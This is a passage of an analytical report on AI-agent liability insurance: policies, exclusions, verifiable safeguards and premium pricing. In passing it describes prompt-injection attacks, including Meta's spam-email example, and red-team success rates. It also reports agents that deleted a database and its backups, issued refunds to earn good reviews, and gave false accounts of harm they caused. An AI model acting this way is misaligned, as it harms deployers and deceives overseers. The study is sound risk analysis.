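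Most details of these policies come from the sellers. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by Big I, a trade association of insurance agents, described Testudo's policy before its launch in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges from Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026) repeats the start-up Harbor's description of its service. Armilla describes its cover in *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*. CSIS compares several of the products.

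| Seller | Highest reported limit | What the policy covers | Known demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC | $50 million | Harm by an agent, such as leaking customers' data or inventing a company policy | Certification under AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1 |
| Armilla | $25 million | Other people's financial losses from AI errors, and claims over AI output | None reported |
| Munich Re (aiSure) | Not reported | An AI system performing worse than agreed | A measurable target for accuracy or errors |
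| AXA XL | Not reported | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | The customer must develop or deploy its own generative model |
| Testudo | Not reported | Legal claims over AI errors, defamation, copyright, injury, property damage and leaked data | No "invasive, time-consuming audits" |
| Harbor | Not reported | Losses that remain after Harbor's controls | An inventory of all agents, and measurement after every change |

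AIUC makes the most explicit demand before it issues a policy. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, was the first company to buy cover on the basis of AIUC-1. It reports that its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. The insurance covers agents that ElevenLabs's customers deploy, but the tests examine the developer's product and can't show whether a retailer using it has a person approving refunds.

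Munich Re has sold aiSure since 2018. Munich Re and the customer agree on a target for the AI system, such as a maximum error rate, and Munich Re pays if the system misses it. If an agent proposes refunds for a person to approve, the effect of switching off approval depends on which errors the policy counts. If it counts the wrong refunds that the agent proposes, switching off approval doesn't change the measured error rate. If it counts the wrong refunds that customers receive, switching off approval makes a payout more likely, so Munich Re would need to separately require the customer to keep the approval step.

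AXA XL's cover excludes companies that only use someone else's AI service, such as ChatGPT, so it may not cover a retailer that bought its agent from a developer. Testudo, by contrast, targets companies that use other firms' AI and declines developers that sell AI products. It promises to avoid long audits, which simplifies buying but makes a missing approval step easier to overlook.

Since February 2026, Armilla and the insurer Chaucer have offered a joint product, Vanguard AI, that addresses gaps between policies by combining AI liability, cyber, and technology errors and omissions cover. Its rules for dividing a claim are agreed in advance, which should reduce disputes over which insurer pays. But Armilla's summary describes the cover for model errors as insurance against third parties' losses, which suggests that a retailer couldn't use it to claim for refunds it had overpaid.

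Harbor comes closest to catching the change in July. It checks each decision an agent makes against the company's rules, blocks any that break them, and measures the agent again whenever its model, tools or data change. But the company sets those rules, so if the retailer raised its approval threshold from $5,000 to $500,000, a system enforcing its rules would let the forged invoice through. To prevent that, Harbor would have to treat a weaker rule as a new risk and raise the price or restrict the cover. Its public description doesn't mention doing either.

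None of the six seems to publish its full policy wording or application form, so it is unclear what any of them could do about the September claim. None seems to publish a discount for human approval, sandboxing or logging either. AIUC's Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that systems that pass its audit could get better terms, as cars with airbags do, but gave no figure. Trout and colleagues recommend discounts for safeguards and report that cyber insurers give up to 25% off for excellent security. A 25% discount on the retailer's $18,000 premium would save it $4,500, slightly more than the $4,000 a year that human approval costs it. AI insurers may already offer similar discounts in private quotes, but developers can't design agents to earn discounts they don't know about.

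### Whether exclusions make agents safer

CSIS accuses insurers of "regulating by withdrawal". A growing number of insurers are securing the right to refuse cover at any price, instead of telling companies which safeguards would earn it. CSIS argues that for many businesses an activity they can't insure is effectively forbidden. It worries mainly that AI will be adopted more slowly. Slower adoption isn't the same as less safety, since fewer agents would also cause fewer accidents. But a blanket exclusion deters careful companies as well as careless ones.

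Insurers reply that they never priced this risk. CSIS itself quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, which found that general liability insurers don't model, underwrite or price AI risks. Lam told Insurance Journal that without exclusions an underwriter might refuse to insure a customer at all. Trout and colleagues call exclusions "a healthy market correction", though AIUC gains customers when other insurers exclude AI.

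The reply is strong where cover was silent. An insurer that never asked about an agent wasn't monitoring it, so excluding the agent ends no monitoring. It can also make the deployer more careful. With the chances of loss used earlier, the retailer's agent causes expected losses of $18,000 a year, of which the insurer bears $10,800 and the retailer $7,200. Say that human approval costs $4,000 a year and halves all of these losses:

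- Under silent cover with no discount, the retailer saves $3,600 by keeping the approval step, so it drops it.
- Under an exclusion, the retailer bears every loss and saves $9,000, so it keeps the step.
- Under a policy that names the agent, the insurer saves $5,400 and can offer a $1,000 discount. The retailer then gains $4,600 in total and keeps the step.

On these figures, an exclusion does as much for safety as a well-priced policy, though the retailer pays for the accidents that still happen. But the exclusion changes the retailer's behaviour only if the retailer knows about it. The insurer Chubb warns in *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI* that many organisations carry "silent AI risk" without realising it, including exclusions that could affect their claims. A retailer that overlooks a one-page amendment at renewal will be as careless as if it were insured, and will then bear the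 whole $400,000.

Exclusions do more damage when they replace a requirement to give good answers about AI governance, because customers then lose a reason to maintain their safeguards. Insurers also stop learning from accidents they no longer pay for. For that reason Trout and colleagues, although they welcome the correction, also describe exclusions as a market exit with no clear way back.

Munich Re's head of AI insurance, whom they cite, expects companies to buy back the cover they have lost. That would improve safety only if the new policies required safeguards, and Testudo's promise of no long audits suggests that some sellers will compete by requiring less. Amendments that restore AI cover under specific, well-defined conditions may be more useful. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, lawyers at Slaughter and May, report that some insurers are introducing them. If human approval of large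 payments were one of those conditions, the retailer would have a reason to keep that step all year and would still be covered for mistakes its staff failed to catch.

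## Which agent safeguards an insurer can observe and verify

A condition that a human approves the retailer's large payments is of little use to an insurer that can't tell whether anyone is doing it. The insurer has three things to find out about any safeguard:

- whether it exists, meaning that the retailer has an approval step at all
- whether it works and stays on, meaning that someone reads the payments, in July as well as in January
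- whether it reduces losses, meaning that the retailer loses less money than it would without the step

An inspector can see a building's fire sprinklers, open a valve to check the flow, and look up how much less damage fires do in buildings that have them. No safeguard for AI agents does as well on all three counts yet. An insurer can check a spending cap in minutes. It can also easily see that an approval step exists, but it has trouble checking that the step works. Evidence on how much any of these safeguards reduces losses is thin because, as Xu and colleagues point out, there is no history of settled claims on AI agents yet. The existing evidence comes from experiments, incident reports and arithmetic.

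### Whether people read what they approve

The retailer can use a screenshot of its payment settings to show that it has an approval step. An insurer will find it much harder to know whether the person pressing the button reads anything first. Most of the evidence on this comes from coding agents, which ask users for permission before running commands or changing files.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

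People also approve agents' actions automatically more often as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study from February 2026, in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent somewhat more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Some of them may be watching the agent instead of approving each step, so automatic approval doesn't always mean that nobody is paying attention.

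A high approval rate also doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the agent's proposals. Most proposals are harmless, and a perfect reviewer would approve all of the harmless ones. If the retailer's agent proposes 1,000 payments and 10 are wrong, a reviewer who catches all 10 approves 99.0% of the payments, while a reviewer who catches only one approves 99.9%. An insurer could hardly tell the two reviewers apart by their approval rates.

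Planting errors and counting how many a reviewer catches distinguishes careful reviewers from careless ones. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to use Claude Code in a test environment, without telling them what it was measuring. Once per session, it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, an AI classifier that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

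Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. People working in someone else's test environment also have less to lose than a company's own staff, so the figure for employees guarding their company's money is probably higher than 13.6%. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the drop during a session, because the stakes didn't change. However, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

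Reviewers did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), which had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these, taking an average of eight seconds per decision. The prompts were few and in plain language, which probably helped. A traveller might have welcomed some of the actions, so the roughly 40% that got through isn't a rate of harmful mistakes.

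Yan also had another group set standing rules for the assistant, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then mostly said yes when asked. People in every group reported feeling in control, so an underwriter learns very little from a retailer's report that its staff feel in control of the agent.

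The value of the retailer's approval step depends on where its staff fall between these results. The agent's expected losses are $18,000 a year, and the step costs $4,000. If every loss begins with a payment the reviewer sees, the reviewer must prevent at least 22% of losses by value to cover that cost. Preventing 13.6% would save about $2,450 a year, and preventing 60% would save $10,800.

User review also fails in ordinary use. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that would let them. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these, usually because no review took place. In 80 of the 105, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions, and in 31 the approval prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action (a few reports count under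 both). Because the collection covers only failures, it can't show how often review succeeds.

### What makes review work, and how to measure it

People seem to review decisions more carefully when they are rare and easy to understand. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. Users often reject a plan only because they want the job done differently, but a rejection does suggest that they read it. The retailer's staff will probably pay more attention if a $5,000 threshold sends them a few payments a day than if a lower one sends them every refund.

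Reviewers also need the right information, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that it may lie outside the action they are judging. An $80 refund for a kettle looks fine until the reviewer learns that it is the fourth refund for the same kettle. OpenAI says that some users of its coding agent approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, because they lack the expertise, are tired, or both.

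Attention also varies from day to day. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews with software practitioners and a follow-up survey, reports that how closely people watched their agents depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, how much time they had and how tired they were. So an insurer that watches the retailer's staff on a quiet morning can't assume they review as carefully in the week before Christmas.

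Trout and colleagues suggest asking for override rates, meaning how often a reviewer rejects or changes what the agent proposes. A reviewer with no overrides in 1,000 payments should worry an underwriter. But a rate of 1% is hard to interpret without knowing how many payments were wrong, so she would need other numbers too:

- the share of payments above $5,000 that have an approval on record
- the time between the request and the decision
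- the number of decisions each reviewer makes in an hour, and whether rejections fall as the shift goes on
- the share of planted errors that reviewers catch

Planted errors show most clearly how well a reviewer catches bad requests. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. The retailer could add 20 bad refund requests to the queue each quarter, set up so that no money moves if someone approves them. Twenty is too few to distinguish a good reviewer from a very good one, but enough to distinguish someone who catches 90% from someone who catches 14%. None of the policies described earlier is known to require such tests.

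### Limits that hold when nobody is looking

A safeguard that restricts what the agent can do doesn't depend on anyone's attention. A sandbox also leaves people with less to review, because the agent asks permission only when it needs something outside it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, published in October 2025, reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Someone who would have faced 100 prompts would face 16, and so stay in the early part of the session, where the testers did better but still missed most of the dangerous commands.

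An underwriter who learns that an agent "has a sandbox" should ask which parts of the agent it restricts. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but the agent's file tools and its connections to outside services run directly on the user's machine. Other setups put the whole program inside the sandbox. A sandbox also has to restrict both files and network access. At PocketOS, limits on files might have kept the agent from finding the access token, and limits on network access might have stopped the delete command from reaching Railway. An engineer can check either limit by telling the agent to cross it and seeing whether the operating system blocks the attempt. A passed test shows that the limit worked that day, but somebody could loosen it later.

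Narrow permissions are similarly easy to check if the insurer gets a list of every credential the agent can find. A list of only the access that PocketOS had deliberately given the agent would have looked reasonable, but it would have missed the other credentials the agent could find. In the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues analysed, 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. Keeping agents inside their projects might have prevented roughly that share. Xu and colleagues argue that an insurer can price cover for an agent only if the agent has a defined role with bounded permissions. Without those limits, the agent's behaviour in one run is too poor a guide to its behaviour in the next.

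Spending caps are probably the easiest safeguard to verify. The retailer can set a limit of $5,000 a day on refunds in its account with the payment company, which enforces the limit whatever the agent does. The insurer can ask to see the setting and look for days when refunds exceeded it. If someone checks the refund totals every week, the agent can lose at most $35,000 before anyone notices, which is below the retailer's $50,000 deductible. If nobody checks for six weeks, as happened with the agent that sought good reviews, the maximum is $210,000. A cap therefore works best with regular checks, and it doesn't protect the order database.

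For data, the equivalent safeguard is making actions reversible. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could determine the outcome, 40% of the harm was permanent, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% was easy to undo. People are more likely to post about serious losses than about files they quickly recovered, so the true share of permanent harm is probably lower. The same researchers built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes.

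Backups are the more common way to make deletion reversible, but asking whether they exist isn't enough. PocketOS had backups, and the agent deleted them along with the database. A better check is for the insurer to ask the retailer to restore last night's orders from a copy that the agent can't access.

### The rule of two and attacks through what an agent reads

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets out a condition that an insurer can check mostly by reading an agent's configuration. It deals with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them. Meta calls this an unsolved weakness of all large language models. Until someone solves it, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in any one session:

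- A: it processes input that the company can't trust
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world

The worst attacks need all three. In Meta's example, a spam email contains instructions for an email assistant to gather private messages from the inbox and send them to the attacker. This works only if the spam reaches the assistant and the assistant can both read the inbox and send mail. The owner could stop the theft by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, keeping it away from private data, or having a person check each message before it goes out.

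The retailer's agent has all three properties, because it reads messages from strangers, looks up order records and sends money. Meta says such an agent shouldn't run on its own and needs at least human approval or another reliable check. The retailer could have a person approve each refund, or let the agent refund only the card that paid for the order. An underwriter could check most of this from three lists: what the agent reads, what it has access to, and what it can do without approval. She wouldn't need to judge how clever the model is or how well its developer trained it. Trout and colleagues would also have her ask whether the person in charge of AI risk can explain the rule, as a quick test of how well they understand agents.

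Some agents are harder to check this way. Meta allows an agent to switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. For example, an agent could browse the web and then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files. The underwriter would have to know the order of these events, which a list of settings doesn't show.

The rule also covers only one kind of loss. Nothing in Crane's account suggests that the PocketOS agent read anything hostile, so it may have had only properties B and C and satisfied the rule when it deleted the database. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. Meta also warns that users may confirm actions blindly, which matters when a company relies on human approval to comply.

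Other defences try to recognise malicious input or block the actions it leads to. An insurer can see whether they are switched on, but only attacking the agent shows how well they work. In July 2026 the testing firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, in a study that Anthropic commissioned and published. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the equivalent protection.

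The results without these protections are more useful to an underwriter. Without them, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against the Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The defence added to Claude had almost no successful attacks left to stop, so the test is weak evidence of how good that defence is. OpenAI's defence cut successful attacks by about 70%. The choice of model made a larger difference than either defence, so an insurer should ask which model the agent runs on and whether the developer can change it without telling anyone.

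### Logs and tests before release

Insurers can easily observe and verify logs. An underwriter can pick a date at random and ask for a record of everything the agent did that day. The records should come from the surrounding software rather than from the agent's own account, because the agent may misreport what it did. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account in 11%.

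A log does not prevent harm by itself. The agent that sought good reviews could have logged every refund for weeks without anyone reading the log. Logs do help an insurer determine whether a claim falls under the policy, and Trout and colleagues warn that without them a claims adjuster may have little evidence beyond the policyholder's account. Even good logs may not show the cause if the agent followed a hidden instruction on a web page that has since changed.

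Logs can reduce losses if software acts on them while the agent is still working. Xu and colleagues use the log to score each action, mainly by whether anyone could undo it. Their system then calls for human review or a sandbox when the expected saving in claims exceeds the cost of interrupting. On 1,000 records of coding agents' work, this cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. The records came from real work, but the researchers used their own rules to assign a dollar value to each loss. The score was also only moderately good at spotting trouble. Given one run that went wrong and one that didn't, it rated the one that went wrong as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

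An insurer can easily confirm that an agent was tested before release by reading the test report. But the report only describes the agent as it was on the day of the test. If the retailer connects the agent to a new payment system a month later, or the model provider replaces the underlying model, the results may no longer apply. The underwriter should at least check that the version in the report matches the version in use. Tests can show how often an agent fails, but nobody has yet linked good test results to smaller claims.

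| Safeguard | Can the insurer see it? | Can it check that it works and stays on? | Evidence that it reduces losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Yes, in the settings | With difficulty: it needs planted errors or records of each decision | People caught 14% of dangerous commands in one experiment and 60% of unrequested actions in another |
| Sandboxing | Yes, if it asks what the sandbox covers | Yes, by testing the boundary, though the settings can change | No loss data; 84% fewer prompts to review |
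| Narrow permissions | Yes, if the list includes every credential within reach | Yes, by trying forbidden actions | Indirect: 42% of reported harm went beyond the agent's project |
| Spending caps | Yes, in the payment account | Yes, from payment records | Arithmetic: the cap limits each day's loss |
| Reversible actions | Partly; a backup may be within the agent's reach | Yes, by restoring a copy | Indirect: 40% of reported harm was permanent |
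| Logging | Yes | Yes, by asking for a random day's records | None by itself; a 72% cut in the worst simulated losses when logs trigger review |
| Defences against malicious input | Yes, in the settings | Only by attacking the agent repeatedly | One defence cut successful test attacks by about 70% |
| Pre-release testing | Yes, from the report | Only for the version tested | None yet |

Spending caps are the easiest safeguard to observe and verify, with sandboxing and narrow permissions close behind. Human approval, which insurers and commentators mention most often, is among the hardest to verify. An insurer could reasonably require the limits it can check and treat approval as an extra until the retailer provides data on how its staff review the agent's actions.

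### Questionnaires, audits and outside scans

Insurers mostly learn about safeguards from a questionnaire. It takes the retailer an hour or two, costs the insurer almost nothing, and raises few privacy objections because the retailer chooses what to write, but it is the weakest evidence. Trout and colleagues say that policyholders often answer incorrectly, through misunderstanding or on purpose. Before the accident, PocketOS could have said in good faith that its coding agent had no permission to delete the live database. If the questionnaire asks only whether a human approves payments, a company that reads each payment and a company that approves them unread can both answer yes.

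Underwriters may be too easily reassured. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one in five businesses said they had mature governance for autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap doesn't measure how often underwriters are wrong, but it gives little reason to think that current questionnaires are finding many problems.

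In a document audit, an outsider reads the access lists, incident records, test reports and history of changes. This catches honest mistakes and shows whether anyone has thought about what happens when the agent fails. It can miss differences between written procedures and what staff do when they are busy. It takes days of skilled work, and the retailer has to hand over papers that describe its weaknesses. A customer's lawyer might later demand the same papers as evidence of negligence, which gives the retailer a reason to keep them short or not write them. Even so, an outside check is better than a company's own description, as Trout and colleagues argue, though AIUC sells such checks.

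Cyber insurers found they could check some things themselves more cheaply by scanning an applicant's systems from the internet. A scan takes minutes, and scanning made it practical to cover many small firms. It works because a web server responds to anyone who connects to it. The responses often reveal which software the server runs, whether that software is out of date and which services its owner has left open. The customer has to do very little, and privacy objections are mild because the scan collects little that a stranger couldn't.

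An agent's important settings aren't visible from the public internet. The retailer's refund limit is in its payment account, the approval rule is in its internal software, and the agent's access tokens are in files that no outsider should be able to read. A scan of the retailer's website might find a chat window and perhaps identify the company that built it, but it wouldn't show whether the agent can refund $50 or $50,000. Similarly, a scan of PocketOS's public systems would not have shown what its coding agent could do with a Railway token. Scan results are in principle more trustworthy than a customer's documents because the insurer collects them itself, but a good audit shows far more about an agent's permissions.

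### Tests of the running agent and data from model providers

Testing the agent directly gives much better evidence. Trout and colleagues describe four kinds of test:

- Benchmarks give every agent the same tasks, so scores are comparable but say little about a particular shop.
- Performance evaluations use realistic work, such as 500 of the retailer's typical refund requests, and count the mistakes.
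- Red teaming means attacking the agent on purpose to see how badly it can fail.
- Chaos testing breaks something around the agent, for example by feeding it false data from another system, to see whether the damage spreads.

These tests usually examine the agent and not the people around it, so they reveal nothing about human approval unless testers plant errors. Testing a copy of the agent with invented customers is safe, but the copy may not have the same permissions as the live agent. Testing the live agent risks real refunds and deletions. Either way, the tester sees the retailer's instructions, connected systems and weak points, and a test reveals more when the tester has more access.

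Cost is the main obstacle for a small customer. Two days of an engineer's time at $1,500 a day would use more than 40% of the $7,200 left from the retailer's premium after expected claims. Automated tests would cost less, and a developer could pay for one set of tests for all the shops that use its agent, though those tests wouldn't cover each shop's own settings.

Continuous usage data would show changes that the other methods miss, such as the retailer switching off approval in July. Trout and colleagues want model providers and cloud companies to share such data with insurers. A provider could report which model version a customer runs, whether content filters are on, how often it blocks the customer's requests and which tools the agent calls. Records of each run could show whether human checkpoints trigger when they should. Broad categories of output could show that an agent insured for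 customer support has started giving financial advice.

Anthropic's figures on Claude Code show that a provider can already measure some of this. An insurer would want to know a single customer's approval rate and the share of its sessions that start without prompts. Reporting on each extra customer should cost little once the reporting tools exist, but Trout and colleagues say providers still need to build them.

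The data would have gaps even then. A provider might see the agent ask to pay $400,000 but not whether a person at the retailer read the invoice first. Companies that run downloadable models on their own machines wouldn't appear in the data at all, and each provider would have only part of the data for companies that use several. A provider's records may also mix the traffic of all the shops that use one developer's agent, in which case the developer is better placed to report on each shop.

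This source also raises the most serious privacy objections. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user's prompts and the files that Claude reads go to the company's servers. The retailer's prompts and files could include customers' names, addresses and complaints, and the prices it has negotiated with suppliers. The customers never agreed to let an insurer read their information. Anthropic took the flagged Claude Code sessions in its safety analysis only from accounts that had opted in to the use of their data, and an insurer would need permission at least as clear. A provider may also have an interest in a disputed claim, because its records could help establish whether the model or the retailer's setup caused the loss.

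Most of these objections apply less strongly to totals than to transcripts. To enforce a condition on large payments, the insurer needs to know how many payments exceeded $5,000 last month, how many of those had an approval on record and how long the decisions took. The retailer's payment software could send those numbers without customers' names. The insurer would ask for the full logs only after a large claim, when the retailer has its own reason to hand them over.

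## How a safeguard becomes a lower premium

If the underwriter is satisfied that someone at the retailer actually reads the large payments, she has to decide how much to take off the premium, and the retailer has to decide whether the saving justifies the staff time.

### The premium formula and the retailer's approval step

Trout and colleagues sketch how an insurer could price an agent:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × correlated loss) ÷ (1 − margin)

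Severity is the cost of one loss. Probability is the chance of a loss each time the agent does its job, and exposure is how many times a year it does that job. Multiplying the three gives the expected loss for the year.

The other three terms adjust that figure up or down, with 1 meaning no change. "System" reflects the agent's design and safeguards. "Sector" reflects the line of business, since a mistake usually costs more at a brokerage than in a stockroom. "Correlated loss" is an extra charge for causes that could hit many policyholders at once. Dividing by one minus the margin then adds the insurer's share. Trout and colleagues call the margin a profit margin, but it also has to cover staff and brokers.

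Suppose the retailer has grown, and its agent now makes 100,000 payments a year. One payment in 50,000 goes badly wrong and costs $40,000, so the expected loss is $80,000 a year from two such payments. Suppose also that the policy has no deductible or coinsurance, all three adjustments start at 1, and the margin is 30%. The premium is then $80,000 ÷ 0.7, or about $114,300.

Having a human approve large payments would halve the losses and cost $30,000 a year. Whether the retailer does it depends on how much of the improvement the insurer passes on:

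| | No approval | Approval, fully risk-based premium | Approval, 15% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected losses | $80,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Premium | $114,300 | $57,100 | $97,100 |
| Cost of approval | $0 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Retailer's total cost | $114,300 | $87,100 | $127,100 |

Approval costs the retailer $30,000 and avoids $40,000 of losses, so an uninsured retailer would choose it. An insured retailer would also choose it if the premium were fully risk-based, because the premium would fall by about $57,100. A 15% discount saves only about $17,100, which doesn't cover the cost of approval. The discount has to exceed about 26% before the insured retailer comes out ahead.

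An insurer that believed the approval step halved losses would have good reason to offer 30% off. It would collect $80,000 and expect to pay $40,000 in claims, leaving $40,000, compared with $34,300 if the retailer had no approval step. So a 15% discount suggests that the insurer doubts the step halves losses. In this formula, the percentage discount equals the percentage of losses the insurer expects the safeguard to prevent. The Claude Code testers described earlier caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so an insurer that expected the retailer's staff to do no better would offer a 13.6% discount.

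The insurer's own costs also limit the discount. The formula halves the margin along with the losses, but staff and brokers cost about the same either way. If the insurer still needs its full $34,300 margin, it can cut the premium by only the $40,000 it saves in claims, or 35%. The approval step is still worthwhile for the retailer at that discount. But if the insurer also has to spend $12,000 a year checking that the retailer's staff read what they approve, it can cut the premium by only $28,000, and the retailer will drop the step.

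### Discounts in other kinds of insurance

Insurers have rewarded safeguards for decades, and the reported reductions are mostly below the 26% that the retailer needs:

| Insurance | Reported reduction | What earns it | Same percentage of the retailer's premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Up to 25% | Excellent security, such as multi-factor authentication and robust backups | Up to $28,600 |
| Anaesthetists' malpractice | Mostly 15% to 25% | Monitoring patients' oxygen and carbon dioxide | $17,100 to $28,600 |
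| Nuclear | Up to about 40% | Good engineering safety reports | Up to $45,700 |

The cyber and nuclear figures come from Trout and colleagues. The nuclear figure is a difference between premiums, so it may compare the best plants with the worst instead of with average ones.

Only a premium reduction as large as those in nuclear insurance would persuade the retailer to pay for human approval. Nuclear insurers can justify such large differences in premiums partly because they inspect the plants themselves. According to American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety*, the insurer's on-site inspections help it evaluate and rate risks and are independent of those by the federal regulator and the industry's own inspection body. A nuclear plant's premium can cover the cost of such inspections more easily than the retailer's can.

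The anaesthesia discounts are the closest parallel to a discount for human approval, because they rewarded a particular precaution that people had to keep taking. Turpin (1990) surveyed them state by state in *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced*. Turpin worked for the American Society of Anesthesiologists, whose monitoring standards the discounts promoted. In 1987 Massachusetts approved discounts of 15% or 20%, depending on the type of policy, for anaesthetists who followed the standards and used pulse oximeters and capnographs (devices that measure carbon dioxide in a patient's breath). Texas began with a 6% discount that year and had raised it to 25% by 1990.

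For one common type of policy in Massachusetts, the premium of a participating anaesthetist fell from $24,268 to about $13,800 by July 1990. About a third of that fall came from the 20% discount, which gave doctors a reason to adopt the monitors early. The rest came later, when the insurer moved anaesthetists into a lower risk class.

Claims fell at the Massachusetts insurer, which had received six to eight a year for injuries from lack of oxygen. It received none from January 1988 to March 1989 and two in the following 11 months, one of which it traced to faulty equipment. These are small numbers, and the doctors who signed up may already have been more careful. A Colorado insurer also reported fewer claims after issuing safety guidelines, although it didn't require doctors to follow them or offer a discount for doing so.

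People at the time disagreed about the cause. In *Anesthesiologists’ Malpractice Premiums Declining*, Pierce gave much of the credit to standards and monitoring devices, but listed better training and better-organised departments among the other possible causes. Pierce was president of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, which published both articles. The record shows that insurers will pay for a specific safeguard, but is much weaker evidence that the payment made patients safer.

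### What discount would change an engineering decision

The discount needed to justify a safeguard depends on the safeguard's cost relative to the premium. A daily spending cap takes minutes to set, so 1% off, or about $1,100, should be plenty. Justifying human approval takes a 26% discount because it uses staff time all year. That percentage could be higher or lower at another company, depending on how many payments staff read and how much the company pays for insurance.

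Some of the most useful changes are up to the developer, who may not hold the policy. Trout and colleagues cite CaMeL, a design that keeps an agent's instructions separate from the data it reads, so that text in an email can't redirect the agent. They want insurers to reward such designs more than filters that try to recognise malicious text, because a creative attacker can get past a filter.

Suppose a developer would have to spend $500,000 to rebuild its agent this way. No single retailer would pay that for a 5% discount worth $5,700 a year. But if 200 retailers of the same size use the agent, their discounts add up to more than $1.1 million a year, and the developer could raise its price to recover the cost. This works only if insurers give a deployer credit for the developer's design and the deployer knows about the credit when it chooses an agent.

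### Estimating losses before there are claims

The example assumed that approval halves losses. An insurer would normally learn this from claims, but the retailer's own would take years to show it. The retailer averages two losses a year, so it has about a 41% chance of having one or none in a given year even if nothing improves.

Pooling customers helps, but less so for rare losses. If a loss hits 2% of retailers a year and approval halves that rate, an insurer with 1,000 customers who use approval and 1,000 who don't would expect 10 losses in the first group and 20 in the second. If approval did nothing, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

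Severity is easier to estimate. Trout and colleagues point out that many agent losses resemble losses insurers already know. A data breach costs much the same whether an employee or an agent leaks the data. Insurers' private records are especially useful because public databases of AI incidents rarely include dollar amounts. Red teaming can help estimate the worst case by showing, for instance, how large a payment an attacker can get the agent to make.

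In principle, insurers can also measure exposure. They usually estimate it from a company's size or revenue, but the number of payments an agent makes is a better guide, and the retailer's payment company already counts them.

Probability is the hardest part to estimate. Trout and colleagues suggest using performance evaluations as "quasi-actuarial" data, with the failure rate in realistic tests replacing a claims history. Such tests measure the current version of the particular agent the insurer is covering, while industry averages mix well-built agents with bad ones. AIUC sells certification that includes such tests, so it has a stake in insurers accepting them.

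Tests work best for common mistakes. If the agent gets two of 500 realistic refund requests wrong, its true error rate is probably between 0.05% and 1.4%, and more tests would narrow that range. But the $40,000 losses occur once in 50,000 payments, so 500 ordinary test payments have only about a 1% chance of producing one.

An insurer can get around this by testing the situations that lead to large losses. Suppose the retailer's records show that it receives 40 forged invoices a year, and the agent pays 5% of forged invoices in tests. The insurer can then expect two such losses a year, even without any claims data. It still has to assume that the test forgeries resemble real ones and that criminals won't send more once they learn the agent can be fooled.

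Insurers already use causal models, which work out how a loss would happen, for other rare events such as hurricanes, terrorism and cyberattacks. Trout contrasts these with actuarial models, which project past losses forward. In Trout's case studies, insurers could generally price known dangers even when they couldn't measure them exactly, but they struggled with dangers nobody had thought of. An AI agent can also cause losses in ways its insurer hasn't thought of. For example, a tester who checks only for forged invoices won't find an agent that approves refunds to earn good reviews.

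Test results can therefore replace some claims data, mainly for frequent errors and dangers the testers know to look for. They are also more useful for ranking agents than for setting a price in dollars. An insurer could reasonably charge less for an agent that pays 1% of forged invoices than for one that pays 5%, even if it is quite unsure what either should cost to insure.

### Pricing a single run of an agent

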